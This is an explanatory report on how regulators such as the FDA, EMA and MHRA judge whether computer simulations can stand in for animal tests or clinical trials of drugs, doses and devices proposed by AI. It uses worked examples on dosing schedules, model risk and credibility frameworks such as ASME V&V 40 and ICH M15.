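# When can simulation replace real-world testing of interventions proposed by AI?

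## What is model-based evidence, and what would it replace?

Model-based evidence is a prediction from a computer model used to support a decision about the real world. An engineer can find out whether a metal implant will crack by flexing samples until they break, or can calculate the stresses inside the metal. A pharmacologist can find out how much of a drug is left in the blood after three weeks by drawing blood, or can solve an equation. Companies send both kinds of calculation to the agencies that license medicines and medical devices, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually alongside physical tests and occasionally in place of one.

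### More proposals than tests

AI systems now propose drugs, doses, devices and treatment rules faster than laboratories and hospitals can try them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. One result is a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which 41% of the 637 respondents reported, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved toward later stages such as physical experiments. The survey recruited through online panels, which may have drawn in more heavy users of AI than a random sample would, and nobody counted the hypotheses, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of these changes than of their size.

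Mathematics largely avoids this problem because a computer can check a formal proof. For a predicted protein function, as Hall points out, someone has to build the protein and test it in a living system. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a similar test of existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two drugs, and the company's AI agent, Co-Scientist, chose three. In live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's three blocked the scarring. Although the agent's choices did better, researchers still needed the cell test to find out which drugs worked.

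The drug rentosertib shows how long the later tests take. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026) used one AI program to choose the protein to target and another to design the molecule. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that its fastest projects go from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he said, as quoted in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026). In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in the drug's large final trial, known as Phase 3. On Proffitt's timeline, results should come in December 2029 and approval, if all goes well, in September 2030, nearly eleven years after the company identified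 the protein. Insilico also owns software that predicts the results of clinical trials and uses it on this drug, but it is still running the trial.

### What each stage of testing can show

Drugs and devices go through broadly similar sequences of tests. Bench tests come first and use materials, machines or cells. They give engineers close control, letting them vary one load at a time and continue until something breaks, which nobody could do inside a patient. But bench tests don't include a liver to break down a drug or an immune system to react to an implant. Animal tests use a whole living body, so they can reveal damage to an organ that nobody thought to examine on the bench. The FDA requires the sponsor of a new drug (the company or person who submits a product and its evidence to a regulator) to submit animal and toxicity data before any person takes the drug.

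Small human trials follow animal studies because species differ in how they absorb, clear and tolerate a drug. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and measures what the body does with the drug. Phase 2 tests for signs of benefit and helps find the right dose. According to RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a textbook for people who prepare regulatory submissions, the later part of Phase 2 normally settles the dose and dosing schedule, which Phase 3 then confirms. The rough counterpart for devices is the early feasibility study, which NAMSA's *Guide to Understanding the FDA Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) Process* describes as a study in a few people that informs the design before the larger, decisive trial.

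The large randomised trial adds two things, the first of which is more patients. If a side effect occurs in a fraction *p* of patients, the probability that a trial of *n* people includes no case of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a side effect that occurs in one patient in 100, a trial of 50 people has a 61% chance of missing it, and a trial of 300 has a 5% chance. For one that occurs in one patient in 1,000, a trial of 300 still has a 74% chance of missing it, which is one reason regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval.

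The second is a fair comparison. Patients are assigned to treatments at random, so the groups differ systematically only in the treatment they get. Any difference in how they fare is due to either the treatment or chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. Rentosertib's Phase 2 trial was randomised too, but it split 71 patients into four groups and lasted only 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine reported that the volume of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. The groups averaged fewer than 18 patients and the disease lasts for years, so this result was a reason to run a bigger trial, which will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks.

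The FDA estimates that only about 25–30% of drugs in Phase 3 move on to the next phase, even though all of them had already passed laboratory tests, animal tests and small trials. Clinical research is also the longest and most expensive step in development, according to RAPS, so sponsors would most like to skip the trials that most often overturn earlier results.

### Mechanistic, learned and hybrid models

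In FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), a public briefing on the agency's device guidance, the FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan placed computer models on a spectrum from mechanistic to learned. Mechanistic models are built from known physics, chemistry or physiology, such as Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration. Learned models are fitted to data by machine learning. Hybrids fall between the two. Some are mechanistic models with a part fitted to data, and others are learned models trained on the output of a mechanistic one, usually to get similar answers faster.

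Suppose, for example, that an AI system searches thousands of dosing schedules in a simulator and proposes giving an approved cancer drug every six weeks instead of every three, at twice the dose. Patients would make half as many trips to hospital. A large randomised trial supports the three-week schedule, but the only evidence for the six-week schedule comes from the simulator.

The mechanistic part of such a simulator can be very simple. Suppose the body clears the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration *C* in the blood, so that d*C*/d*t* = −*kC*, and the half-life, the time *C* takes to halve, is three weeks. One old dose raises the concentration by 1 unit. After enough doses, the concentration reaches the same low point *T* just before each dose. On the old schedule, half of the drug remains after three weeks, so *T* = (*T* + 1)/2, which gives a low point of 1 and a peak of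 2. On the new schedule, a quarter remains after six weeks, so *T* = (*T* + 2)/4, which gives a low point of 0.67 and a peak of 2.67. The average over time is unchanged, but the peak is a third higher and the low point a third lower.

The simulator can predict this without any patient trying the new schedule, but it predicts only the drug's concentration in the blood, and patients care about tumours and side effects. To predict whether a lower low point would let the tumour grow, or whether a higher peak would harm the heart or the nerves, the simulator needs a second part, an exposure-response model, which relates the amount of drug in the body to its effects. Modellers usually fit that part to data from people on the schedules already in use, so the fitted curve may not hold for concentrations those people never had. FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026),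 a guideline that drug regulators and industry wrote together, lists both kinds of model, along with models of disease progression and machine learning, and allows developers to use them alone or in combination. The guideline uses "model-informed drug development" to mean using modelling and simulation as evidence in decisions about drugs.

### Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of a change

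A model can accurately predict what will happen to patients and still be wrong about what a new treatment would do for them. Suppose a hospital has records of 200 people on the cancer drug, 100 robust and 100 frail. Whichever dosing schedule they are on, 80% of the robust patients and 40% of the frail ones survive the year, so the schedule makes no difference. But the doctors tend to relax the schedule for patients who are doing well, and have let 60 of the robust patients and only 20 of the frail ones go six weeks between doses.

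In the six-week group, 48 robust and 8 frail patients survive, which is 56 out of 80, or 70%. In the three-week group, 32 robust and 32 frail patients survive, which is 64 out of 120, or 53%. A learned model that sees only schedules and survival will predict 70% and 53%, and those predictions will hold for new patients at the same hospital as long as the doctors keep assigning schedules the same way. But if everyone is moved to six weeks, overall survival stays at 60%, although the model predicts 70%.

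The first kind of prediction is enough for some purposes, such as planning how many beds a ward will need. A proposal to change treatment needs the second kind, and a randomised trial measures the effect of such a change directly. A mechanistic model has an advantage here because the interval between doses is a term in its equations, which the modeller can change. This advantage holds only if the equations are still accurate at the new interval.

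The same distinction applies to two newer uses of models. A digital twin is a model that predicts the course of one patient or object. It makes the first kind of prediction when it forecasts how a patient will fare on her present treatment, and the second kind when a doctor uses it to choose between treatment schedules. An in silico trial is a simulated trial of a product on virtual patients. It depends on the second kind throughout because its purpose is to compare treatments.

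### Four ways a model can change a test

"Replacing a test" covers several quite different proposals. For the six-week schedule they would look like this:

| What the model does | In the example | What people still test |
|---|---|---|
| Informs the design | The simulator singles out six weeks as the interval worth trying | A full randomised trial of six weeks against three |
| Shrinks the test | Predictions of how patients fare on the old schedule make up for some of the comparison group | The same trial with fewer patients |
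| Replaces part of it | The simulator supplies the evidence on tumour control | A small trial of blood levels and side effects |
| Replaces all of it | The sponsor asks for approval on the simulation alone | Nothing until patients receive the schedule in ordinary care |

In the first row, a mistaken proposal wastes money and time, and the trial exposes it. But if the simulator wrongly discards a good schedule, nobody tests the schedule or discovers the mistake. In the last row, patients in ordinary care are the first people affected by the error.

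Even the case in the last row relies on real-world data. The cancer drug has been through a large trial on the old schedule, and the simulator uses data from that trial. The sponsor would skip one further trial of a drug that doctors already know. Skipping rentosertib's Phase 3 trial would be a much bolder step, because the evidence on its effectiveness in humans comes largely from that 12-week trial of 71 patients.

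### The terms regulators use

Regulators start from the question of interest, the specific real-world question that the decision depends on. The FDA wants this question to be narrow. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but "Does the implant resist fatigue fracture under the worst load its makers expect?" is about right. For the cancer drug, the question might be whether six-weekly dosing controls tumours as well as three-weekly dosing, without more severe side effects. The context of use is the model's stated role and scope in answering that question, including what other evidence will be used alongside it.

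Model influence is how much weight the model's output has in the decision relative to that other evidence. It increases from the first row of the table to the last, and FDA guidance generally counts it as high when the model is the sole support for a decision. Decision consequence is how severe and how likely the harm is if the decision is wrong. Together they make up model risk, which determines how much proof a regulator asks for. These ideas come from ASME V&V 40 (the ASME standard), which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for models of medical devices. The drug guideline is partly based on it.

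The proof concerns credibility, meaning justified trust in a model's predictions for one context of use. A model may be credible for predicting blood levels but not survival. Verification checks that the programmers entered the equations correctly and that the computer solves them accurately. It needs no patients. If the simulator gives anything other than 0.67 for the low point on the six-week schedule, there is a bug or a numerical error. Validation compares predictions with real-world data the modellers did not use to build the model, such as blood samples from a later group of patients. Applicability is how well the conditions of that comparison match the conditions of use. If all the samples come from people on three-weekly doses, the match is imperfect even if the predictions fit those samples well.

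Uncertainty quantification measures how far off a prediction could be, and why. One cause is that patients clear a drug at different speeds. If a patient's half-life for the cancer drug is two weeks instead of three, the switch to six-weekly dosing lowers the low point from 0.55 to 0.29, a fall of nearly half, compared with a third in the standard calculation.

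## What do current rules let a model replace?

In the United States, a drug company can legally use a computer model instead of an animal test when it asks to start human trials. No comparable rule lets it skip the human trials. To approve a new drug, the FDA needs "substantial evidence" that it works, which US law defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones. Recent rule changes therefore mostly concern early testing, and they leave the FDA to decide case by case whether a model is good enough.

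### Animal tests before the first human trial

In December 2022, Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which ended the US requirement to test experimental drugs on animals before giving them to people. The requirement dated from 1938, according to *Despite Modernization Act FDA Still Requiring Animal Testing*, an appeal by the campaign group Species Unite. *Congress, FDA advance policies to phase out animal testing*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the alternatives the Act allowed: tests on cells, small devices that imitate organs, bioprinted tissue and computer models.

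The Act did this by replacing the term "animal" tests with "nonclinical tests", which it defines to include tests on cells, chemical tests, animal studies and tests conducted "in silico", meaning on a computer. US law therefore counts a simulation as a kind of test. The sponsor still has to submit data before the first human trial, but the data need not come from animals.

Congress did not order the FDA to rewrite its regulations, which kept referring to animal studies for nearly four years. On 21 September 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a direct final rule, the kind an agency publishes without proposing it first because it expects no serious objection. The rule replaces "animal tests" and "animal studies" with "nonclinical tests" and "nonclinical studies" in the regulations for drugs and biological products (medicines made from living sources, such as antibodies and vaccines). According to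 the agency, it neither prohibits animal studies nor changes the standard of evidence. A model that was too weak to support a human trial before the rule is therefore still too weak. The rule mainly removes a reason for caution, because companies could read the old wording as requiring an animal study.

The rule is not yet in force. Rise for Animals, a group that campaigns against animal research, gives the timetable in *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026). The public can comment until 7 December 2026. If the FDA receives significant adverse comments, it will withdraw the rule and start again through the slower, ordinary process. Otherwise the rule takes effect on 4 February 2027 at the earliest. Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who announced the rule, resigned with effect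 from 4 December and that Sara Brenner is to replace him.

A later commissioner could also reverse the rule. The FDA Modernization Act 3.0 would make that harder by requiring the change by statute. The Senate passed its version unanimously in December 2025, and the House passed a different one on 20 July 2026. As of late September, the House bill was before the Senate, and the two chambers still had to agree on one text before it could go to the President.

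The U.S. House of Representatives' *FDA Modernization Act 3.0* (2026) would give the FDA one year to change 21 listed provisions and any others that need matching changes. The new wording would take effect as soon as the agency published it. Like the FDA's own rule, the bill doesn't specify how good a model has to be.

### Validating a method and qualifying it

The FDA addressed that question in a draft published in March, *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026). "New approach methodologies" is the regulators' term for newer alternatives to traditional animal studies, including computer models, human cells grown on chips, and tests on simpler animals such as zebrafish.

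The draft has four principles. Suppose a sponsor has a model that predicts liver damage. The first principle is context of use, so the sponsor might state that the model will help choose the dose for the first human trial. The second is human biological relevance, so the sponsor would explain why the processes in the model resemble those in a human liver. The third is technical characterisation, which means showing that the method is reliable and that others can reproduce its results. The fourth is fitness for purpose, which means showing that the predictions are good enough to help reviewers make this decision about the dose.

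The draft doesn't say which methods can replace which studies, and it doesn't cover drug discovery, when companies look for promising molecules. It isn't binding, even on the FDA, and a final version wouldn't be either. Sponsors may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

Much of the confusion about the draft comes from two similar words, "validate" and "qualify." A developer *validates* a method by gathering evidence that it works for a stated purpose. In this guidance, validation includes biological relevance and reproducibility as well as comparing predictions with new real-world data. The FDA *qualifies* a method by formally accepting it for a stated use, and other sponsors can then rely on it for that use without having to establish again that it is acceptable. Qualification is optional. A company can submit an unqualified model with a single drug application, and reviewers will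 judge it for that drug alone. Qualification takes extra work, so it makes most sense for a model that many companies want to use.

Drug companies broadly supported the draft but wanted more detail. *Industry says FDA's guidance on animal testing alternatives needs work* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes several of the 118 comments the FDA received. Genentech pointed out that the draft says a test "does not necessarily need to be validated" but elsewhere calls validation "critical". The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, warned that this contradiction could discourage companies from using the new methods, since few are fully validated. Otsuka, a Japanese drug company, suggested that the FDA state which methods need no validation, except where a method replaces a required animal study.

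Amgen, another drug company, asked the FDA to distinguish between exploratory, supportive, partial-replacement and stand-alone uses. The lack of this distinction is probably the draft's most important omission. A company that runs a simulation alongside an animal study risks little if the simulation is wrong, but a company that drops the animal study needs to know beforehand what the agency will accept. Genentech also asked why only the FDA's centre for drugs had signed the draft, and not the centre responsible for cell and gene therapies.

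Rise for Animals objects on different grounds that new methods must be validated, while regulators presume that animal tests are appropriate even though those tests never had to pass the same check. The group is right that the standards differ. But drugs that look dangerous in animals seldom reach people, so there are few human results for comparing the two approaches on the drugs that matter most.

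### What the FDA has accepted so far

FDA's April 2026 progress report, *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies*, describes the first year of the agency's plan to make animal studies the exception. Over 15 years, 49% of the new methods that companies submitted to its drug centre were computer methods and 44% were tests on cells or tissues. These figures count submissions, so they don't show how often a model was accepted or replaced an animal study.

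The FDA's qualification programme for novel tools became permanent in July 2025 and had more than 16 active submissions in early 2026. The examples in the agency's progress report are all cell-based: livers and kidneys on chips, a chip that imitates tissue from pregnancy, and heart cells used to predict dangerous heart rhythms. None of the examples is a computer method, although computer methods make up nearly half of what companies submit with their drugs and may be among the other submissions.

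In December 2025 the agency also qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of treatments for a fatty liver disease. Patients still take the drug and have the biopsies, so the tool helps measure a trial's results but does not predict them.

The clearest reduction in animal testing is for monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made proteins that bind to a chosen target in the body. Companies developing them for diseases other than cancer used to dose monkeys for six months. Under draft guidance from December 2025, three months are enough if the company adds an assessment of all the evidence on risk, which can include computer models. In some cases, companies can skip the monkey studies.

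A typical antibody programme uses 144 primates at up to $50,000 each, for a total of up to $7.2 million. That is about 1% of the FDA's figure of $650–750 million for developing an antibody. Halving the longest study also saves at most about three months of a development time of up to nine years. The change therefore does little to speed up the testing of new proposals, but it matters a good deal for the animals. The FDA expects it to spare hundreds of primates a year, though the agency has not yet set up its planned system for tracking animal use.

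Validated alternatives exist for testing for some kinds of harm, such as allergic skin reactions and impurities that damage DNA. The FDA acknowledges that there are none yet for harm to a developing fetus or for toxicity from long-term use. Both can take months or years to appear in people, so they are among the harms for which a reliable simulation would save the most time.

The FDA justifies changing course by arguing that animal tests often mislead. It reports that over 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals never win approval, mostly because of problems with safety or effectiveness that appear only in human trials. But that figure includes safe drugs that didn't work, leaves out the dangerous drugs that animal tests stopped, and can't show that another method would do better.

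The agency's strongest example is TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys tolerated at up to 500 times the planned human dose. In 2006 it caused life-threatening immune reactions in all six healthy volunteers who received it, because its target works differently in people. The FDA adds that tests using human blood and immune cells can now predict such reactions. But according to the title of the paper it cites on those tests (Vessillier et al., 2015), the whole-blood version predicted this reaction poorly, so methods based on human biology have to be checked too.

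### Which models the documents cover

Three further documents deal with model quality, each with a different scope. The FDA's 2023 guidance on computer models of medical devices, the subject of Pathmanathan's briefing, covers mechanistic models and excludes standalone machine learning.

M15, the international guideline on model-informed drug development, is much broader. Regulators adopted it in January 2026, and the FDA published its own version in June. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) applies to "both current and emerging" methods, including machine learning, and covers biological products as well as conventional drugs. However, it sets out general principles and leaves the technical details of building a model to the accepted practice for each method.

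The third document, an FDA draft from January 2025, covers the use of AI to support decisions about drugs and biological products, but not drug discovery. It is unclear whether the agency has finalised it. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that the departures of the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had raised doubts about how quickly the agency would carry out its AI plans. Diamantas said then that AI remained a top priority, but he has since resigned.

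Put together with the March draft on new approach methodologies, the documents cover some AI simulations twice and others not at all:

| Simulation | Documents that cover it |
|---|---|
| A mechanistic model of the stresses in an implant | The 2023 device guidance |
| A learned model that predicts the same stresses | None of the four |
| A learned model of blood levels on a new dosing schedule | M15 and the 2025 AI draft |
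| A learned model that predicts liver damage before the first human trial | M15, the 2025 AI draft and the March 2026 draft |
| A simulator that an AI system uses to choose which molecule to make | None, unless the sponsor later submits its predictions |
| A hospital's own learned rule for dosing an approved drug | None, if nobody applies to the FDA |

The second row shows the clearest gap. An AI system searching thousands of implant designs would benefit from the speed of a learned model. A sponsor can submit such a model, but no document sets out what the FDA expects. One way around this is to search with the learned model and then run the mechanistic one on the chosen design, so that the FDA receives evidence from a kind of model its guidance covers.

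Excluding drug discovery is easier to defend, since later tests should expose a badly chosen molecule. The regulator needs to judge the simulator only when a sponsor wants to replace one of those tests with the simulator's predictions.

The hospital's dosing rule is more troubling because it may reach patients without any such test. US doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug on a schedule that its label doesn't mention. If the maker of the cancer drug wanted to add six-weekly dosing to the label, it would have to apply to the FDA, and M15 would cover its simulator. A hospital could adopt the same schedule on the advice of its own AI system without applying for a new label. If a company sold the system as software, the FDA might regulate it as a medical device, but the 2023 device guidance would not cover a simulation that relied only on machine learning.

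### Europe and the United Kingdom

The M15 guideline took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2026. Such guidelines are not laws, but companies usually have to justify departing from them. The European Medicines Agency has also issued a formal opinion on one statistical method for trials that use digital twins.

The agency does not license most medical devices. Independent organisations called notified bodies check the riskier ones against the EU's device regulation. The regulation requires manufacturers to pay attention, where appropriate, to modelling results "the validity of which has been demonstrated beforehand". It therefore accepts models as evidence in principle, but that phrase does not specify how a manufacturer should demonstrate validity.

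Differences between countries' rules matter because companies usually want to sell a drug in several countries. The FDA points out in its progress report that developers have to satisfy the strictest regulator among their intended markets. If one agency accepts a simulation but another requires the animal study, the company still has to run the study. RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* describes a paper that also lists international agreement among the main problems still to solve.

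In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees both drugs and devices, and belongs to the international council that produced M15. For devices, a consortium led by the University of Manchester published a framework in October 2026 for using computer-simulated patients to support regulatory decisions, according to The Biotech Times' *Manchester-led team maps path for virtual patients in device regulation* (2026). The consortium's framework has no legal force of its own, so a manufacturer that followed it would still have to persuade the device's assessors that the virtual patients were a good enough substitute for real ones.

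## How do regulators decide how much proof a model needs?

Regulators ask for more proof when a decision depends more on a model and when a wrong decision would do more harm. A simulator that helps a company choose a dosing schedule to test in a trial needs only modest proof, because the trial should expose a bad choice. The same simulator needs much stronger proof if the company wants to sell the drug on that schedule without a trial, so a regulator could reasonably accept it for the first use and reject it for the second.

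### The method step by step

Regulators decide how much proof a model needs using a method from the ASME standard, which builds on older techniques for checking models. According to *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, a paper on simulated patients for testing automated critical-care devices, the standard helps users work out how rigorous the checks need to be but gives no step-by-step instructions for running them.

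To use a model to show that a metal implant will not crack, a company first writes down the question of interest and the context of use. The question has to be about the implant, so "Does the model calculate stresses accurately?" does not qualify. The context of use includes where the model's main inputs come from and which outputs matter. In an example from the FDA's briefing on its device guidance, engineers combine a model's predictions with fatigue tests on real implants to estimate the margin of safety.

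Next, the company rates model influence and decision consequence, which ranges from inconvenience for the patient to serious injury or death. It finds the model risk by placing the two ratings on a grid.

Model risk depends on how much a company relies on the model and how harmful a mistake would be, not on how likely the model is to be wrong. When a listener at the FDA's briefing asked about this, Pathmanathan answered that decision consequence, the harm part of the rating, has nothing to do with the model. To assess it, the company supposes that it has answered its question wrongly, for whatever reason, and considers what would happen to patients. An excellent model and a crude one therefore get the same rating if they do the same job. Improving the model doesn't lower the rating, but it helps the model pass the checks that the rating calls for.

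The company then plans those checks, ideally gets the regulator's comments on the plan, carries it out, and judges whether the results justify the proposed use. That judgement depends partly on how close the prediction is to the safety limit. Suppose the real stress on an implant could be 10% higher than the model predicts. The error hardly matters if the predicted stress is half of what would crack the metal, but if it is 95%, the implant might crack.

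If a company sets its targets before it has any results, it can't as easily choose ones that its model happens to meet.

### Three versions of the method

According to the FDA's summary, the agency wrote its 2023 device guidance because companies often submitted models without a clear argument for trusting them. The ASME standard also left a gap, because it assumes that engineers will validate a model against well-controlled bench tests. That works for a model of how much a metal implant heats up in an MRI scanner, which engineers can measure on a bench but hardly inside patients. It works less well for a simulated patient, which engineers can't compare with anything on a bench.

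The guidance therefore recognises eight kinds of evidence. Three compare the model with independent data from bench tests, from animals or individual patients, or from populations. Two come from checking the code for bugs and estimating numerical error and uncertainty under the conditions of use. The other three concern how well the model fits the data used to tune it, whether it reproduces known behaviour that nobody built into it, and whether its assumptions are plausible.

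The FDA recommends that every submission cover bugs, numerical error and the model's ability to reproduce real-world behaviour. A company can support a claim about that ability with validation, but it may also offer a good fit to the tuning data or an argument that the model is plausible. Both are weaker evidence than validation. A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit the data used to tune it and still fail on new data.

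FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the AI draft mentioned earlier, proposes a seven-step version for learned models used in drug development. Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* lists the draft as not yet final. The first three steps closely follow the ASME standard, although that standard was written with physics-based models in mind. The fourth step is longer and focuses on data, because learned models depend so heavily on them. The sponsor describes where the training data came from, whether they represent the patients concerned, and how it kept the test data separate. If a person will work alongside the model, the sponsor should test the two together.

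M15 turns the method into a form, the assessment table, which a company begins when it plans the modelling and completes when it submits the results. The three versions line up like this:

| Stage | Device guidance (2023) | AI draft (2025) | M15 assessment table (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Step 1 | Step 1 | A separate table for each question |
| Context of use | Step 2 | Step 2 | Includes the data used to build the model |
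| Rating | Step 3: model risk | Step 3: model risk | Model risk, plus model impact |
| Plan | Steps 4–6: choose the evidence, set a target level for each check, explain why it should be enough | Step 4: describe the model, its data, its training and its testing | Technical criteria, and why the approach suits the question |
| Execution | Step 7 | Step 5 | Outside the table |
| Judgement of adequacy | Step 8 | Step 7 | Summary of the results and the company's conclusion |
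| Report | Step 9 | Step 6 | The completed table and separate analysis reports |

The versions can rate the same model's risk differently. In a hypothetical case in the FDA's AI draft, a manufacturer uses cameras and an AI model to check how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A badly filled vial could lead to a medication error, so the decision consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch, so the model influence is low. The agency rates the overall risk as medium. Under M15, when the two ratings differ, the more influential one may determine the result, so a company could justify a rating of high.

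The sample of vials also catches only some of the model's mistakes. It will show if the model is wrong about a whole batch. But if one vial in 1,000 is underfilled and the model passes it, a sample of 50 vials has a 95% chance of containing no underfilled vials. Other evidence makes a decision less dependent on a model only where that evidence could catch the model's mistakes.

### What M15 adds

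The biggest addition is model impact, which measures how far the proposed approach departs from what regulators normally require or expect. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a review of simulated trials, lists it among the differences between M15 and the device guidance.

Impact and risk can differ. If regulators have for years accepted simulation as the usual way to answer a dosing question, one more such simulation would have low impact, even if a wrong answer could kill someone. A company might also propose an entirely new kind of simulation to settle a minor question about taking a drug with or without food. Its impact would be high, although a mistake would do little harm.

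In the FDA's text of M15, model risk determines how thoroughly a company has to evaluate its model. Model impact more loosely informs planning, discussions with the regulator and the assessment of evidence. In practice, a high rating is a reason to talk to the agency before spending money on a simulation that reviewers may not accept in place of the usual study.

M15 also asks for technical criteria, the tests a model and its results must pass before anyone uses them to answer the question. For the cancer drug, the company might require the simulator to predict the lowest blood level on six-weekly dosing to within 20% in at least nine out of ten patients. The company should explain why it chose these figures and why they are strict enough for the model risk.

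The company should also write them into a model analysis plan, which sets out the aims, data, methods and checks. A modeller who has seen the results can nearly always find some measure on which the model did well. With a plan on file, reviewers can see whether the company changed its measure afterwards. M15 allows changes, but the company has to report and justify them. The company should make its data and code available to reviewers.

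The protection is incomplete because M15 recommends a plan but does not require one. M15 also counts a plan as pre-defined if it is written before seeing the data or before running the analysis, whichever is appropriate. A criterion is much harder to rig when nobody has yet collected the blood samples it applies to, but much modelling reuses old trials, so a company may know the data well when it writes its plan.

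### From a rating to a list of checks

The ASME standard divides credibility into credibility factors. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents*, a study of the metal mesh tubes that hold arteries open, lists 13 of them. Five concern verification, including software quality and the error from dividing a continuous object into small pieces. Six concern validation, including the number of physical samples tested, the test conditions, and how closely the model's outputs match the test results. The last two concern applicability, meaning whether the engineers measured the right quantities and whether the tests resemble the intended use.

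Each factor has between two and four levels of rigour. The FDA's example is the number of test samples used to validate a model on the bench:

- (a) a single sample
- (b) several samples, but too few to be statistically relevant
- (c) a statistically relevant number of samples

Real implants vary slightly in their dimensions and in the flaws in their metal, so a prediction that matches one implant may have matched it by luck. Testing several implants gives some idea of the variation, and testing enough of them lets engineers estimate how often an implant would fail earlier than the model predicts. The company can justify level (b) if the model risk is medium, but level (c) is the natural choice if the risk is high.

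The levels don't always match the risk ratings. Many companies rate risk on a five-point scale, which includes medium-low and medium-high, but most factors have three levels. At the FDA's briefing, an engineer from the device maker Stryker asked which level to choose when a rating falls between two. Pathmanathan said that, by default, he would choose the lowest level that at least matches the risk, but that a company may try to justify any level.

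*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies this to a metal plate that holds a broken rib together. The researchers rated their model risk as medium-high and set goals for 23 factors, counting subdivisions. They aimed for level (b) or (c) on factors with three levels, and (c) or (d) on factors with four.

After the tests, engineers compare what they achieved with what they aimed for. *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep* did this for a model of how the plastic in an artificial knee wears away. The researchers concluded that the model was credible for low- to medium-risk uses, provided that engineers ran the test and the model in one particular mode. A company using the same model for a riskier decision would need to do more tests, even if nobody had found anything wrong with the model.

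Some factors will usually fall short of the target while others exceed it. Finn Donaldson, who leads a team of device reviewers at the agency, told the briefing that this was fine. That is sensible, but neither the standard nor the guidance has a formula for trading one factor against another. Flawless software, for example, would not make up for having only one test sample, so a reviewer has to look at the individual factors as well as the overall impression.

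Neither drug document gives companies anything like these graded levels to choose from. M15 requires the evaluation to meet accepted standards for the type of model and be proportionate to the risk. It encourages companies to test against independent data and says that such a test can be essential for some uses. The AI draft likewise calls for stricter criteria and more detail when the risk is high.

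### Which patients can skip hospital monitoring?

The FDA's draft guidance on AI describes a hypothetical high-risk model. Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, but the data showed that some were at low risk. For its next trial, the sponsor wants an AI model to predict each participant's risk from laboratory results and other measurements taken before the dose. Those with a low predicted risk would be monitored as outpatients.

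The question of interest is which participants are at low enough risk to go home. The decision would rest on the model's predictions alone, so the model's influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction without proper treatment at hand, so the decision consequence is also high. The model risk is therefore high.

The FDA doesn't take the example further, because the right checks depend on the details of a particular drug. The draft also doesn't suggest a limit on how many of the people sent home may have the reaction. Suppose the sponsor and the FDA agree on at most one in 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is within this limit, the sponsor would need about 3,000 participants whom the model labels low-risk, none of whom has the reaction. If the limit were one in 100, about 300 would be enough.

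The sponsor can test the model on records from the earlier trials without putting anyone at risk. Everyone in those trials stayed in hospital, so the sponsor knows what happened to all of them, including those the model would have sent home. The test participants must be different from those whose data trained the model, and should ideally come from a different trial.

If the evidence isn't strong enough, the FDA lists several options. The sponsor could make the decision depend less on the model, for instance by also requiring a normal blood test a few hours after the dose. It could add safeguards, such as having participants wear a monitor and stay near a hospital. It could collect more data, test the model more rigorously or try a different type of model. It could also replace the proposed use with a safer one, such as keeping everyone in hospital and using the model to identify who needs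 the closest attention.

### Rating the six-week schedule

The proposal to give the cancer drug every six weeks at twice the dose raises two questions: whether the new schedule controls tumours as well as the old one, and whether it causes more severe side effects. M15 recommends a separate assessment table for each question.

If the simulator is the only evidence, its influence is high for both questions. The consequence is also high for both, because a tumour could grow during the longer gap between doses, and the higher peak could damage the heart or the nerves. Now suppose the company also gives the new schedule to 60 patients and measures their blood levels and side effects.

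| Question | Evidence | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it control tumours as well? | Simulator alone | High | High | High |
| Does it control tumours as well? | Simulator and small trial | High | High | High |
| Does it cause more severe side effects? | Simulator alone | High | High | High |
| Does it cause more severe side effects? | Simulator and small trial | Medium | High | Medium-high |

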